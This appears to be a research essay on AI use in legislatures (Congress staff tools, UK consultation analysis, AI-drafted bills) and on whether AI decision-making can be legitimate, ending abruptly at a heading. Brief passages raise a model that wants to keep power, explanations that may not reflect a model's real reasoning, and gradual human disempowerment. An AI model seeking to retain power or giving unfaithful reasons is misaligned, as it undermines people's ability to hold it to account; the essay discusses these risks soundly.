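Both chambers of Congress let staff use chatbots for official work, and in 2025 the House bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot. *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), a Washington Post story published in the Philadelphia Inquirer, describes how lawmakers and staffers use chatbots, based on interviews with more than two dozen of them.

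The clearest cases of automation involve collecting information. One Republican aide gave Claude years of his text messages and told it to build a database of every reporter he had dealt with, including what he had pitched to them and which exchanges had gone badly. When his boss wanted a television interview about surveillance law, Claude found a contact immediately. Much of the aide's knowledge of whom to call, which is supposed to be the tacit part of a press aide's job, was recorded in his text messages. Roll Call's *Congress has been slow on AI. This staffer tried his own thing* (2026) describes a simpler tool, a bot that follows action on the House floor in real time. Zachary Florman, another communications director, built it after a colleague asked for a way to track when the clerk announces the next week's bills.

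Staff also use AI for work that calls for more judgement. A third aide writes amendments to spending bills with Copilot, and his subcommittee has used AI to suggest hearing witnesses and help write their questions. Representative Keith Self's office built a tool that summarises new bills, recommends floor strategies and drafts a regulatory impact statement. According to the Committee on House Administration's *Chairman Steil Delivers Opening Remarks at Full Committee Hearing*, each analysis costs less than a dollar. Nobody has published a test of how good the tool's recommended strategies are.

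The time saved can be modest. Sydney Broome, a press secretary, told the Post that AI saves her three or four hours a week. Public relations specialists, the closest occupation to hers, have an exposure score of 0.583. If AI halved the time spent on that share of a 40-hour week, it would save nearly 12 hours. Broome is only one person, though, and she deliberately limits her use of AI. She uses Claude to find a reporter's address but not to write to them, and she won't use it for anything in her boss's name.

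Her restraint is voluntary, since House rules give offices a lot of freedom. Staff may not give a chatbot constituents' personal information, use it to make deepfakes or personnel decisions, or let it finalise legislation. Most of the staffers interviewed didn't know the rules, and nobody could name a case of the House or Senate punishing someone for breaking them. In June 2026 an aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna pasted a chatbot's answer into the official summary of an amendment to a defence bill, including the time stamp and the words "Claude responded". Evidently, the person who was supposed to handle the text last didn't read it.

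Offices with stricter rules than the House's feel some pressure to relax them. Senator Elissa Slotkin bars her staff from using AI for final products such as floor speeches, and holds unannounced checks. But a press secretary in another office with strict limits complained that her competitors had an unfair advantage, since her own team could "churn out so many op-eds" with AI. People familiar with House operations similarly said the chamber adopted AI quickly because Congress can't oversee an executive branch that works faster than it does. This counts against the expectation that governments will adopt AI slowly because they face little competition. Copilot, the official tool, has spread more slowly than the commercial ones, and only about half of its 6,000 licences are in use. Microsoft designed it to refuse requests to criticise a party or politician, so it can't help with a good deal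 of a press secretary's work.

State legislators often have fewer staff, and some use AI for more of their work. Amber Hulse, a state senator in South Dakota, where lawmakers have no full-time staff, uses it for policy research, constituent email, speeches and writing legislation. She isn't replacing an aide, but South Dakota now has less reason to start hiring them. Other legislators refuse to use AI for drafting. In Quorum's *How AI Is and Isn’t Changing State Legislatures*, the state senator VanValkenburg calls having AI write a law "really a no-go", partly because drafting tends to be a communal process. Legislators are largely free to decide for themselves. Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* reports that no regulation requires a human to draft legislative text, and the House's ban on letting AI finalise a bill is only internal guidance.

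### Sorting consultation responses

The British government runs about 500 consultations a year, asking the public to comment on planned policies. Officials or outside consultants then read the replies and group them by theme. This analysis can take months and cost up to £100,000 per consultation, according to *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* by the Incubator for AI, a government team. The Incubator built Consult, a tool that finds themes in the responses, assigns each response to one or more of them, and displays the results on a dashboard for officials to check. Consult sorted the responses to the water industry review.

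The first live test of Consult, in 2025, used about 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Its F1 score, which measures how well two sets of labels match, was 0.76. In its simplest form, F1 is twice the number of matching labels divided by the total number of labels in both sets. If reviewers attach ten labels to a batch of responses and the tool attaches eight, seven of which match, the score is 14 divided by 18, or 0.78.

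Reviewers in the Scottish test left Consult's themes unchanged for 60% of responses. Most of their corrections involved a few troublesome themes, and the corrections made almost no difference to which themes were most common. The median time to review a response was 23 seconds. Some of the agreement may come from deference, because a busy reviewer is likely to leave a plausible label alone.

The review of the water industry was a stronger test because the evaluators also measured how far the experts agreed with one another. According to the UK government, Consult had an F1 score of 0.79 against one group of experts and 0.82 against the other, while the two groups scored 0.74 against each other. In the same release, the government reports that Consult agreed with at least one group 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. This comparison is less fair, because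 matching either of two groups is easier than matching one in particular. But even the F1 scores suggest that Consult sorts responses about as consistently as experts do.

The water review also needed far less checking. At 23 seconds each, reading more than 50,000 responses would have taken around 320 hours. The experts spent 22 hours, or less than two seconds per response, so they can't have read them all. The Independent Water Commission's *Interim summary of responses* confirms that its comparison with human reviewers used a sample. This was deliberate policy, as DSIT, the science department, had announced in *Government-built Humphrey AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* that officials would soon stop reviewing every response to major consultations, though they would always review the themes and how Consult sorted responses into them. AI therefore now sorts most individual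 responses, and people check the system instead of each response.

That works well for finding out which opinions are common. It works less well for a consultation's other purpose, which is to learn about problems nobody in the department had thought of. A single letter explaining that a proposed rule conflicts with existing law matters more than a thousand letters supporting the rule, and a ranking of themes would put it near the bottom. The water review dealt with this by having people read the responses from stakeholders in full. (A further problem is that AI can also write the responses, which affects how much attention officials should pay to them.)

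Consult is still a pilot. It has supported 38 live consultations in 10 departments and saved tens of thousands of hours, according to the UK government's *Innovation and prototyping*. The often-quoted saving of 75,000 working days a year (more than half a million hours) is an estimate of what it could save if every department used it. The UK government's *Consult* (2026) reports that demand exceeded capacity in July, that there is a waiting list, and that a full rollout is planned for 2027. Local government has also started to use AI for consultations. MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) describes a housing ministry pilot that uses AI to group and summarise comments on local development plans, to give planning officers more time for judgement.

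### Bill summaries at the Congressional Research Service

The Congressional Research Service gives members of Congress confidential, nonpartisan research and publishes summaries of bills. It has fallen behind on the summaries, so it spent two years testing whether AI could write them. At a hearing on 25 June 2026, its director, Karen Donfried, reported that fewer than 3% of the AI summaries met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026) describes a test of six models on about 1,000 bills, while Legis1, a political news and data service, gives the total as 3,000 summaries, of which fewer than 90 would have passed. Both figures could be right if more than one model summarised each bill.

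This result looks very different from the one for the Romanian memoranda, where the best models scored above 4.6 out of 5. The tasks differ, but the marking probably differs more. In the Romanian study, a language model graded how closely each text resembled the official one. The Research Service asked whether a text was good enough to publish under its name, and a text could fail over one wrong date. In testimony to the House subcommittee that funds Congress, Wilson (2026) recalled the acting Librarian of Congress, who oversees the Service, saying that it cannot risk "a single hallucination".

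The 3% figure is also hard to interpret. Donfried didn't break it down by model or year, so it could combine poor results from 2024 with much better ones from 2026. A summary that fails the standard may still save an analyst time if it needs only one correction. The poor results also supported Donfried's request for money to improve the Service's AI, including $1.6 million a year for specialised models and five technical staff. The results are good evidence that the Service couldn't publish the models' summaries unedited, but weak evidence about what current models can do with an analyst checking them. The Service plans a 12-month evaluation of five AI tools, including Claude and ChatGPT, for the 2027 fiscal year, which may provide a more up-to-date comparison.

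For now, the Congressional Research Service has found uses for AI in collecting and interpreting information, but leaves synthesis to its staff. In the Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service*, Donfried explains that analysts prioritise bills heading for a vote, and that an AI tool could identify them. Analysts would still write the summaries. The Service is also using AI to analyse public comments on regulations and to write code for graphics.

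Confidentiality is another obstacle. Members rely on the Service to keep their questions secret, so analysts can't put those questions into an ordinary chatbot. The Library of Congress has asked for $5.4 million to build its own AI platform, and Bloomberg Law's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026) quotes the acting Librarian's warning that without one, "we will be left behind". Money can solve the confidentiality problem, but the accuracy standard will be harder to meet. Offices that care less about accuracy can ignore that standard. Representative Self's staff already get their bill summaries from a model, and the Service can't stop members from choosing faster but less reliable answers.

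### The lawyers who write bills

Members of the House rarely write their own bills. They or their staff take an idea to the Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose nonpartisan lawyers turn it into text that will do what the member wants. The office prepared 30,494 bills and 21,484 amendments in the Congress of 2023 and 2024, though members introduced only 10,564 bills. By 2026 it had 78 attorneys, many more than a few years earlier, but their average experience had fallen by 22% since the Congress that began in 2019.

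Staff and outside groups now draft bills with Claude or ChatGPT before bringing them to the House's legislative drafting office. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* summarises Politico's interviews with eight current and former officials who have worked with the office. The officials described three kinds of error.

The first is choosing the wrong legal instrument. Wade Ballou, who ran the office until 2024, said that AI struggles to tell whether a sum of money should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. A $1,000 deduction saves $220 for someone who pays tax at 22%, while a $1,000 credit saves the full $1,000. An exclusion leaves certain income out of the calculation. Someone who owes no income tax gets nothing from a deduction and often nothing from a credit, but could receive a grant. A bill meant to help poor families could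 therefore miss them if it offered a deduction instead of a grant.

Definitions cause the second sort of error. A bill that defines "state" as the 50 states can exclude Washington DC and tribal nations from a programme the sponsor meant for everyone. The definition is grammatical and looks complete, so a reader would have to think about who is missing to notice the error.

The third is a wrong citation. Many bills consist largely of instructions to change existing statutes, such as striking a phrase from a particular subsection. An instruction with the wrong subsection number may have no effect or may alter a different law. Ari Hershowitz, a lawyer and technologist who has worked with the office, compared such mistakes to introducing thousands of bugs into the legal system. Wrong citations should be the easiest of the three to fix, because a computer can check whether a cited passage exists.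 The House already has software that shows how a bill would change the US Code and returns an error when it can't place a change with confidence.

### Does an AI draft cost more time than it saves?

One person who has advised the office told Politico that its lawyers spend longer fixing AI-drafted legislation than they would need to write it from scratch. This is an anonymous source's impression, and nobody has timed the work, but it is plausible. Before correcting a finished draft, a lawyer has to work out what each clause was meant to achieve and which clauses the sponsor cares about, whereas a lawyer starting from scratch can ask the sponsor what she wants and write that down.

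Warren Burke, who heads the office, testified in March 2026 that text from outside entities, "human or computer", often takes significantly longer to review and revise. Lobbyists were sending the office such drafts long before chatbots existed, and AI now allows any junior aide to produce them too.

When a congressional aide has Claude write a bill, the aide saves an afternoon, but a lawyer in another office spends the next day repairing it. The aide has no reason to stop, even if the House as a whole is losing time. In the Behavioural Insights Team's comparison of evidence reviews, by contrast, the same researcher used the AI and made the extra revisions, and still saved time overall.

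The 72% rise in requests to the office that Politico also cited is weak evidence about the effect of AI. It comes from *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel* (Burke, 2025) and compares only the first 60 days of two Congresses, with 3,271 requests in early 2023 and 5,623 in early 2025. Over the first 13 months, requests rose only 5.7%, from 21,979 to 23,239. Excluding the first 60 days, they fell about 6%, from 18,708 in the earlier Congress to 17,616 in the later one, at a time when chatbots were getting better and staff were using them more.

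The longer trend doesn't point to AI either. Members introduced 6,536 bills in the 2015–2016 Congress and 9,709 in the 2021–2022 Congress, which was nearly over when ChatGPT came out. Almost four-fifths of the increase up to 2024 had happened by then. AI could still have made the work harder without increasing the number of requests, if more of them now arrive with a bad draft attached. Burke told Congress in March 2026 that the office was "bracing for AI to expand our workload", so he seemed to expect the main effect later.

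In 2025 the office responded to its backlog by creating a "formatting only" track for people who bring their own text and don't want a legal review. This leaves the lawyers more time for clients who do want a review, but it also makes unreviewed AI text more likely, because an aide can now have an AI-written bill formatted without a lawyer checking it for mistakes. The immediate harm is small because most bills never get past introduction. The risk is greater when leaders attach such a bill to a larger one at the last minute.

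Politico found no wholly AI-written bill that had reached a vote in either chamber. This is weak evidence that there were none, since one staffer said that using AI still feels taboo and that people who do it tend not to mention it.

The drafting lawyers have had less access to AI than their clients. Charlotte Lee, who helped design the House's comparison software, told Politico that members and interest groups can write with AI while the lawyers can't use commercial tools. Burke's March testimony mentioned at least one exception, a group of staff who were evaluating Copilot for tasks such as legal research. If the lawyers get tools that catch wrong citations and missing definitions, the work of reviewing an AI draft could shrink quickly.

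### The Byrd Bot

Some AI drafting has a narrower goal than producing a whole bill. Most legislation needs 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, but a bill passed through a budget procedure called reconciliation needs only a simple majority. The Byrd Rule limits what such a bill may contain. In particular, each provision must affect the budget. Opponents can challenge provisions that break the rule and have them removed.

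The Republican Study Committee, a group of conservative House members, built an AI tool that searches documents and writes legislative text meant to comply with the Byrd rule. The House budget chairman, Jodey Arrington, called it the "Byrd Bot". The group used it in January 2026 in preparing a plan for $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026). In a summary quoted in the article, the group says the tool will also help to "preempt Democrat challenges".

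This is a sensible task to give to AI because the rule is written down, there are decades of past rulings to learn from, and challenges to a draft have clear outcomes. It fits Africa's list of properties that speed up automation better than most political work does. But the hard cases depend on whether a provision's effect on the budget is merely incidental to its policy aim, and the Senate's parliamentarian advises on that after hearing both parties argue. The Byrd Bot can help prepare for that argument but can't settle it. An announcement by the group that built it is not evidence that its text would survive a challenge, which will be tested only when the Senate considers text it wrote.

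### Decisions that come before the text

The choice between a tax credit and a grant is partly a drafting question and partly a policy decision. If a legislative aide hasn't decided which she wants and a chatbot picks one, it has made that decision for her, and she may not notice.

TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* describes how Congress once worked out tax policy before drafting bills. Members first agreed on a policy in outline. Ward Hussey, the House's main tax drafter for much of the postwar period, then questioned their staff about the choices involved, the consequences and the alternatives before he and a colleague wrote the text. In the mid-1990s, the House's tax-writing committee began to require legislative language before it debated a proposal, and outside groups supplied more of the drafts. Bills could now be drafted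 before members had agreed on a policy, and AI has made this much easier.

As a remedy, the blog's author proposes using AI the way Hussey used his meetings. A model could ask the aide whom she wants to help and whether those people owe any tax, then wait for her answers before writing anything. Current models can ask such questions. If aides adopted this practice, many of the errors Ballou describes would become rarer. AI would also take over some of the lawyers' work of questioning clients, though the aide or her boss would still have to choose whom to help.

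So far, AI has mostly taken over finding and sorting information, such as press contacts, floor schedules and the themes of public comments. People's role in producing bill text has mostly shifted to reviewing it, as it has for summaries in offices that still check them. People still produce the Research Service's published analysis, decide the final wording of legislation and cast the votes. They keep control of the wording partly because of a rule and partly because someone has to answer for it. Representative Norma Torres said responsibility for a bill "cannot be outsourced to a chatbot".

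To keep up, the drafting office planned to hire 11 attorneys in the 2025 fiscal year, up from the usual four to six. But Burke described a "training bottleneck", because the experts in each area of law have to train the newcomers as well as draft bills. Four of the 11 were former attorneys of the office, whom he valued because they could help immediately and train others. A reviewer who can spot that a definition leaves out tribal nations is more valuable when aides can produce a bill in minutes, but that skill takes years to develop. Someone who left technical research for this kind of work would at first add to the workload of the experts, whose time is scarcest.

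## Whether political decisions must be made by people

Congress leaves voting and the final wording of bills to people, although a model could do either in seconds. Any good moral reasons for this will still hold as models improve, but if the practice is mostly habit or caution, it may last only until AI has a better record than legislators.

Legitimacy can mean the right to make binding decisions, or people's belief that a decision-maker has that right. People may believe that a popular dictator has the right to rule when he doesn't, and after a scandal they can stop believing that a fairly elected government has it. Surveys measure this belief, so they can suggest whether the public would tolerate an AI system governing. Whether the system would be entitled to govern is a philosophical question that a survey can't settle.

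### Laws that bind people who disagree

The simplest case for letting AI govern is that it might make better decisions. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at recognising them, but he denies that this gives those people a right to rule. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks. A doctor knows more than her patient, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

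Estlund argues that a law binds people partly because the procedure behind it tends to produce good decisions. He can't base a government's authority on consent, because most citizens never gave it. Fairness alone isn't enough either, because flipping a coin between two bills would be fair, but nobody would accept laws made that way. He compares lawmaking to a jury trial. A jailer who privately thinks a prisoner is innocent still should not free the prisoner, because a proper trial has moral force even when the verdict is wrong. It has that force because evidence, cross-examination and joint deliberation make trials much better than chance at reaching the right verdict.

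Estlund also requires that the procedure be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, including mistaken ones. Even if the pope knew God's will, nobody could justify coercing atheists by appealing to Catholic doctrine. Estlund admits that some other procedure might be more accurate than democracy. He claims only that democracy is better than chance and the best of the procedures that meet this requirement.

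An AI system with a good public record might overcome the objection to rule by experts that reasonable people dispute who the experts are. If a system had correctly forecast the effects of hundreds of laws, and anyone could check the forecasts, it might be unreasonable to deny its expertise at forecasting. That expertise would help with questions such as how many firms a revenue threshold would cover. It would help much less with deciding how much risk from AI is worth accepting for faster medical research, because people who disagree about that would also disagree about how to score the answers.

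Citizens might also vote to hand some decisions to AI. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Seth Lazar (2022) bases the right to govern on democratic authorisation. He argues that an official's power over citizens makes them unequal, but that their equality is restored if her power depends on their authorisation. This seems to allow delegation, since legislatures already delegate decisions to agencies. People would have to grant the power and be able to take it back, but they wouldn't have to make every decision themselves.

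### Someone to answer for the decision

Lazar also holds that people must be able to challenge the decisions of those in power and ultimately replace them. *Political Authority and Expertise* quotes a slogan for a similar view: "No preemptive reasons without the standing to hold accountable." A preemptive reason replaces a person's own judgement, as a legal duty is supposed to, so on this view nobody has to defer to a ruler they have no standing to hold to account.

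One reply is that AI is easier to remove than a politician, because a ministry can switch a model off in an afternoon without waiting for an election. But politicians want to stay in office, so the threat of removal also influences what they do beforehand. It is unclear how to give a model the same incentive, and a model that wanted to keep power would alarm alignment researchers.

A more promising option is to have a person answer for decisions that AI makes. Ministers already answer for thousands of decisions by civil servants they have never met. So even if accountability requires a responsible person for every decision, one person could be responsible for a million of them.

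Complex systems make that responsibility easy to hide. Lazar's example is COMPAS, a commercial program with secret workings that American courts have used in decisions about holding people before trial. The head of the company that owned it could have affected decisions in dozens of jurisdictions, without going through any legislature, by telling its engineers to use a different definition of fairness. Lazar wants an audit trail from each decision to the person who made it, and then to the citizens who authorised it. Most of that trail would be missing if a minister signed whatever a contractor's model produced, even though the decision would carry the minister's name.

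### Reasons that citizens can contest

John Danaher's 2016 article *The Threat of Algocracy* makes a different objection. By "algocracy" he means a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part. His argument has three steps:

1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits how far people can do either.
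3. This reliance is therefore a threat to legitimate decision-making.

Danaher illustrates the second step with Amazon's warehouses, where an algorithm assigns each item to wherever there is shelf space. The workers know what the system is for, but they can't find anything without it. Danaher fears that people could likewise know what a system for making public decisions is for without understanding its decisions. He argues that a taxpayer must be able to examine and dispute the factors a program uses to pick out likely tax evaders, not just know that the program does this.

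Human review is the usual remedy, and European data protection law already required it for some automated decisions. Danaher doubts that it works, because some systems are too complicated for any reviewer to follow. If only specialists can follow a system, they gain the power the algorithm had.

Lazar explains why reasons matter even when the results are good. He imagines someone who makes every decision by horoscope and happens to do well. She controls her own life less than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. He thinks a community likewise has less control over its own life when it doesn't know why its officials act as they do.

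Danaher was writing mainly about data-mining programs. A current language model can defend any recommendation in plain English and answer as many questions about it as a citizen asks. However, the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced its answer. Checking whether they are requires technical research, so a government that accepts Danaher's argument has a reason to want more of that research.

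Human decisions can be just as hard to trace. Wiener's staff couldn't tell a newspaper who had made the individual edits to SB 53. Danaher accepts that citizens already defer to experts whose reasoning they can't follow, but he sees this as a compromise that society should overcome if it can. His answer is fair, but it means current governments also fall short of his standard.

### When better results might justify delegation

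Danaher doesn't recommend getting rid of algorithms. An understaffed tax agency could use them to catch more evasion. He also discusses Zarsky's argument that automated screening could be fairer to minorities, because the officials who choose suspects have biases they aren't aware of. Programs can copy those biases, but Danaher thinks careful designers might reduce them. He weighs better results and fairer treatment against the loss of participation and understanding.

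Lazar also allows that a good enough end could justify power that nobody authorised, but only if no less objectionable method would achieve something comparably good. Even then, he thinks some moral loss would remain. An AI system that ran the response to a fast-moving pandemic while parliament couldn't meet might satisfy his condition. An AI system that made ordinary laws rarely would, because legislators can hear its advice and then vote. This gets most of the benefit and leaves the decision with people, unless legislators reject good advice so often, or act on it so slowly, that letting the AI decide would produce far better results.

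### What the public would accept

Surveys find a similar preference for AI as an adviser. *Democracy by algorithm?* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2025) surveyed 990 people in the UK and 2,117 in Japan about AI helping members of parliament to make better decisions, and about AI or robots making decisions instead of them. Respondents in both countries supported help more than replacement, and British respondents were especially opposed to replacement. Answers to the two questions correlated at 0.5, so people who liked one idea tended to like the other. Those who trusted their government were more accepting of both.

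In *With AI through the energy crisis?*, Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026) ran an experiment with 1,205 German citizens that compared politicians deciding where to put wind turbines alone and with AI support. Participants thought the decision made without AI was slightly more legitimate in how it took account of citizens' views. The researchers detected no difference in how participants judged the process or the results. Presenting energy supply as a security threat made no detectable difference either.

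This reaction is milder than general polls suggest. Lünich and colleagues cite a survey in which only about 15% of Germans favoured using AI in political decisions. People may dislike the idea in the abstract but mind it less when politicians stay involved and the task is familiar. But the journal first received the paper in January 2024, so the participants were probably judging AI by much weaker systems than today's.

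People are less willing to let AI decide alone. *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union*, an earlier experiment on EU policy with 572 participants, found that respondents tended to see AI as illegitimate when it was the sole decision-maker. When politicians and AI decided together, people rated the process and results no differently from the existing arrangements.

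Gudiño-Rosero cites a survey in which 25% of respondents favoured letting AI make important decisions about running their country. He also cites a 2024 study in which more than 60% would have approved of giving AI a quarter of the weight in a decision and politicians the rest.

These attitudes could change quickly, because people judge AI by comparing it with human decision-makers. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes an experiment with more than 11,000 people in eight European countries. Thinking about AI made respondents more critical of human recruiters, and thinking about discrimination by human recruiters made them less worried about discrimination by AI. The experiment was about hiring, not politics, but a corruption scandal might similarly make voters less worried about AI. AI can also make human decisions easier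 to accept. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) reports an experiment with 181 people in which seeing other participants' experiences, collected by an AI interviewer, made people view decisions that went against them as more legitimate.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced an AI "minister" called Diella. According to Dawn's *Albania names AI generated minister to avoid corruption* (2025), he said it would decide all public tenders and make them "100-percent corruption-free". Diella had started that January as a virtual assistant on the government's website and had since helped issue 36,600 digital documents.

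Tirana Times (2025) reports that Article 3 of the president's decree appointing Rama as prime minister also made him directly responsible for Diella. The opposition objected, according to Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama's new cabinet and virtual minister*. The decree formally keeps a person accountable for the system, but it could also concentrate power, because a prime minister who controls the program that awards contracts may have more influence over them than he had when another minister was in charge.

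Diella's first year went badly. *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (Sula, 2026) called it a smokescreen for an embezzlement scheme. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026) reports that Albania's information society agency built the original chatbot with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. By September 2026, that agency was under investigation over alleged bid-rigging, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). Later that month, Rama defended Diella at the United Nations, saying his government had created it to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). That is a more modest aim than deciding every tender.

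The allegations concern the agency and don't show that Diella chose the wrong bidder. They do illustrate Danaher's worry about specialists, because the people who write a program's criteria and supply its data can be bribed even if the program can't. Diella is therefore weak evidence about whether AI would award contracts well, and better evidence that calling a program a minister doesn't establish who makes the decisions.

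### Which political jobs the arguments protect

If these arguments are right, people should keep the binding decisions, such as votes and signatures, or at least the power to delegate them and take them back. That mostly leaves AI free to do the research and drafting that come before those decisions.

Danaher's and Lazar's demand for reasons does apply to some of the earlier work. Lazar points out that designing a computer system involves many small value judgements, which people miss if they look only at its output. Drafting a bill also involves such judgements, such as whether to use a tax deduction or a grant. If a chatbot made any of these choices, the member who sponsors the bill should know about them and be able to defend them. An experienced lawyer could explain them to her, but so could a good enough AI tool.

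Advocates have less protection from automation, because they don't make binding decisions. Some do have standing, a recognised claim to speak for themselves or for a group. *Public Conception of Political Authority* holds that officials have legitimate authority when they act "in our name" rather than "for us", and a similar distinction applies to advocates. A union president speaks in the name of the members who elected her. A think-tank analyst may work for the public's benefit, but the public never chose her, so nobody loses a representative if AI replaces her. AI could write the union president's speech, but it couldn't take her place unless the members agreed.

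Constituents have standing because they can vote against their representative. A letter from a voter carries that threat whether she or a model wrote it, provided that she exists and means it. (Advocates can fake such letters, so officials have a reason to check.)

People might also authorise AI to speak for them. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) asks participants separately how far they trust AI agents to represent individuals, communities and organisations. The distinction matters because a person can correct an agent that gets her opinion wrong, and an organisation's board can do the same, but a community often has nobody with the authority to say that the agent is mistaken.

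Standing is a weak reason for a technical researcher to move into politics. She is already a constituent, and if she works at an AI company she can already speak as an employee. Becoming a professional advocate adds little to either role. Organising other people who have standing, such as parents or workers, adds more, because each of them brings a vote or a membership that AI doesn't have. By this argument, an organising director's job is better protected from automation than a policy analyst's.

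### Human decisions in name only

People could keep voting on political decisions after they have stopped working them out themselves. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that even incremental progress in AI could slowly erode human influence over the main systems of society, and that this erosion could lead to an existential catastrophe. They think current trends and incentives could bring this about without openly hostile AI or any single transformative advance.

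Suppose a legislator has a model summarise every bill and recommend a vote. She follows its recommendations and spends the hours she saves meeting voters, so her rivals do the same to keep up. Members who insist on reading the bills fall behind. After a few years, members might all still vote, but hardly any could explain a vote without asking the model.

Danaher describes a similar pattern in chess. When people and computers played as teams, being a top-ranked player could be a disadvantage, because top players were too inclined to second-guess the computer. If deferring to computers is also an advantage in politics, competition will favour members who defer.

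Voters could still remove legislators who only confirmed a model's choices, so the legislature would remain accountable in a limited sense. But Estlund says that juries would lose the quality their authority depends on if jurors put little effort into their verdicts, and the same could be true of such a legislature. Good advice from the model might keep the laws sound, but it would not replace the joint deliberation that Estlund counts among democracy's strengths, or give citizens a representative who understood the reasons for her vote.

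One reply is that legislators have always relied on staff and party leaders when voting on bills they hadn't read, so AI might only change who advises them. But if most offices used the same few models, the shared mistakes that Bowkis and colleagues worry about in alignment research could affect both sides of a vote.

Another reply, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose influence. People who are losing jobs or influence may fight back, and while elections still matter they could vote to slow AI progress. This makes a complete loss of control less likely, but only if people notice in time, which could be hard because a legislature that still debates and votes would look much the same from outside even after people had lost control.

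Kulveit and colleagues don't treat the outcome as inevitable either. They call for more research and data collection, regulation, international coordination and ways to strengthen human influence. In a legislature, that could mean keeping some tasks for people even though AI can do them. Senator Slotkin's ban on AI in floor speeches is a small example, but competition from other offices may weaken such rules unless the whole chamber adopts them.

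## Whether trust and coalition-building need a person

The need for legitimacy protects the jobs of people who vote and sign, but it does little for most advocates. Officials' preference for dealing with people they know may protect advocates more. If that preference rests on something AI can't supply, government-affairs work will stay human for a long time, but AI can compete if officials mainly want useful knowledge and free help.

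### What a former aide knows

Suppose a committee chair opposes the audit requirement in an AI bill. To win her over, the sponsor can offer either a lower maximum fine or a two-year delay for small firms. A lobbyist who used to work for her is sure she will take the delay, because she could tell the chamber of commerce in her district that she had won it for them, whereas a lower fine would look like a favour to Silicon Valley. She has never said this. He knows it from years of noticing which phone calls worried her, and he would struggle to explain how.

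Knowing how to read a committee chair is tacit knowledge. The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that people know more than they can tell, and the economist David Autor has used this idea to explain why computers took over some jobs and not others. Conventional software follows steps that a programmer has written out, and nobody can write out the steps for reading a chair. Machine learning weakens this limit because a model can learn a pattern from examples without anyone stating the rule. But the model needs examples, and its training data does not include the chair's phone calls.

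Some of what lobbyists know is secret rather than tacit. A count of who will vote for a bill is easy to write down, and an AI system working for the lobbyist could use it as well as he can. In other cases the information doesn't exist yet, because a committee chair won't decide what she can accept until somebody makes her an offer, and the advantage lies with whoever can get her on the phone.

### Three theories of what lobbyists provide

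One theory is that lobbyists provide access. As Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014) describe it in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, a lobbyist's main asset is personal contacts, which get clients a hearing from busy politicians. Cheap AI labour doesn't threaten that asset, because a model can prepare a client for a meeting with a senator but can't give the senator more time for meetings. Access may even become more valuable if more people arrive with a polished case and officials respond by listening mainly to those they know.

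A second theory is exchange, in which groups trade campaign contributions or other favours for votes. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, find the evidence for it mixed at best. One study they cite estimated that farm groups won votes on a 1985 bill by giving an extra $180, and it is hard to see why anyone would sell a vote for so little. Such deals are also hard to enforce, since no neutral party will punish whoever breaks them. AI doesn't give a group more money to trade, but it could make broken deals easier to spot, because the group's AI agents could check every amendment a legislator acted on against what he had promised.

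In Hall and Deardorff's theory, lobbyists mostly provide free labour to legislators who already agree with them. Legislators care about many issues and have too few staff, so they welcome research, draft speeches and news of what other members plan to do. This would explain why lobbyists spend most of their time on allies, and why think tanks with no money to give still get meetings. Bertrand and colleagues cite a case from 2009, when lobbyists for a biotechnology company wrote all or part of the statements that more than a dozen House members made on health care.

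AI competes directly with this kind of help. Decades ago a senator said that lobbyists could tell him in half an hour what would take him hours to read. Some members of Congress now ask chatbots questions they might once have asked a lobbyist. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Senator Tommy Tuberville asks ChatGPT about Medicare on long drives across Alabama and compares it to talking to an expert. While working on a housing bill, Representative Mike Flood asked a chatbot where private equity firms were buying family homes.

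Hall and Deardorff's model also suggests how cheap AI labour would weaken a lobbyist's influence. Suppose an office has 100 hours of staff time and spends 20 of them on AI safety. If a lobbyist hands over a finished speech that saves ten hours, the office will spend most of those hours on its other priorities. She does better to offer an hour of her own work for every hour the staff put into AI safety, which Hall and Deardorff compare to a matching grant. Progress on that issue then takes half as much of the office's own time, so the office has a reason to move staff onto it.

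The offer works by making one issue easier for the office to work on than the rest. If a model supplies research on every issue for almost nothing, more research from the lobbyist no longer gives AI safety that advantage. The office will then be short of what Hall and Deardorff say only a legislator can bring, such as her standing with colleagues and her own effort.

This would hurt small public-interest groups, because research cited by Hall and Deardorff suggests that credible expertise is their main advantage over other lobbies. If an AI safety group has good researchers but no donors, its research is the best thing it can offer, and that would become less valuable. A company that can also contribute to campaigns would lose less. The group's reputation for accuracy might still matter, because an office has to decide which research to believe.

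### When the senator leaves

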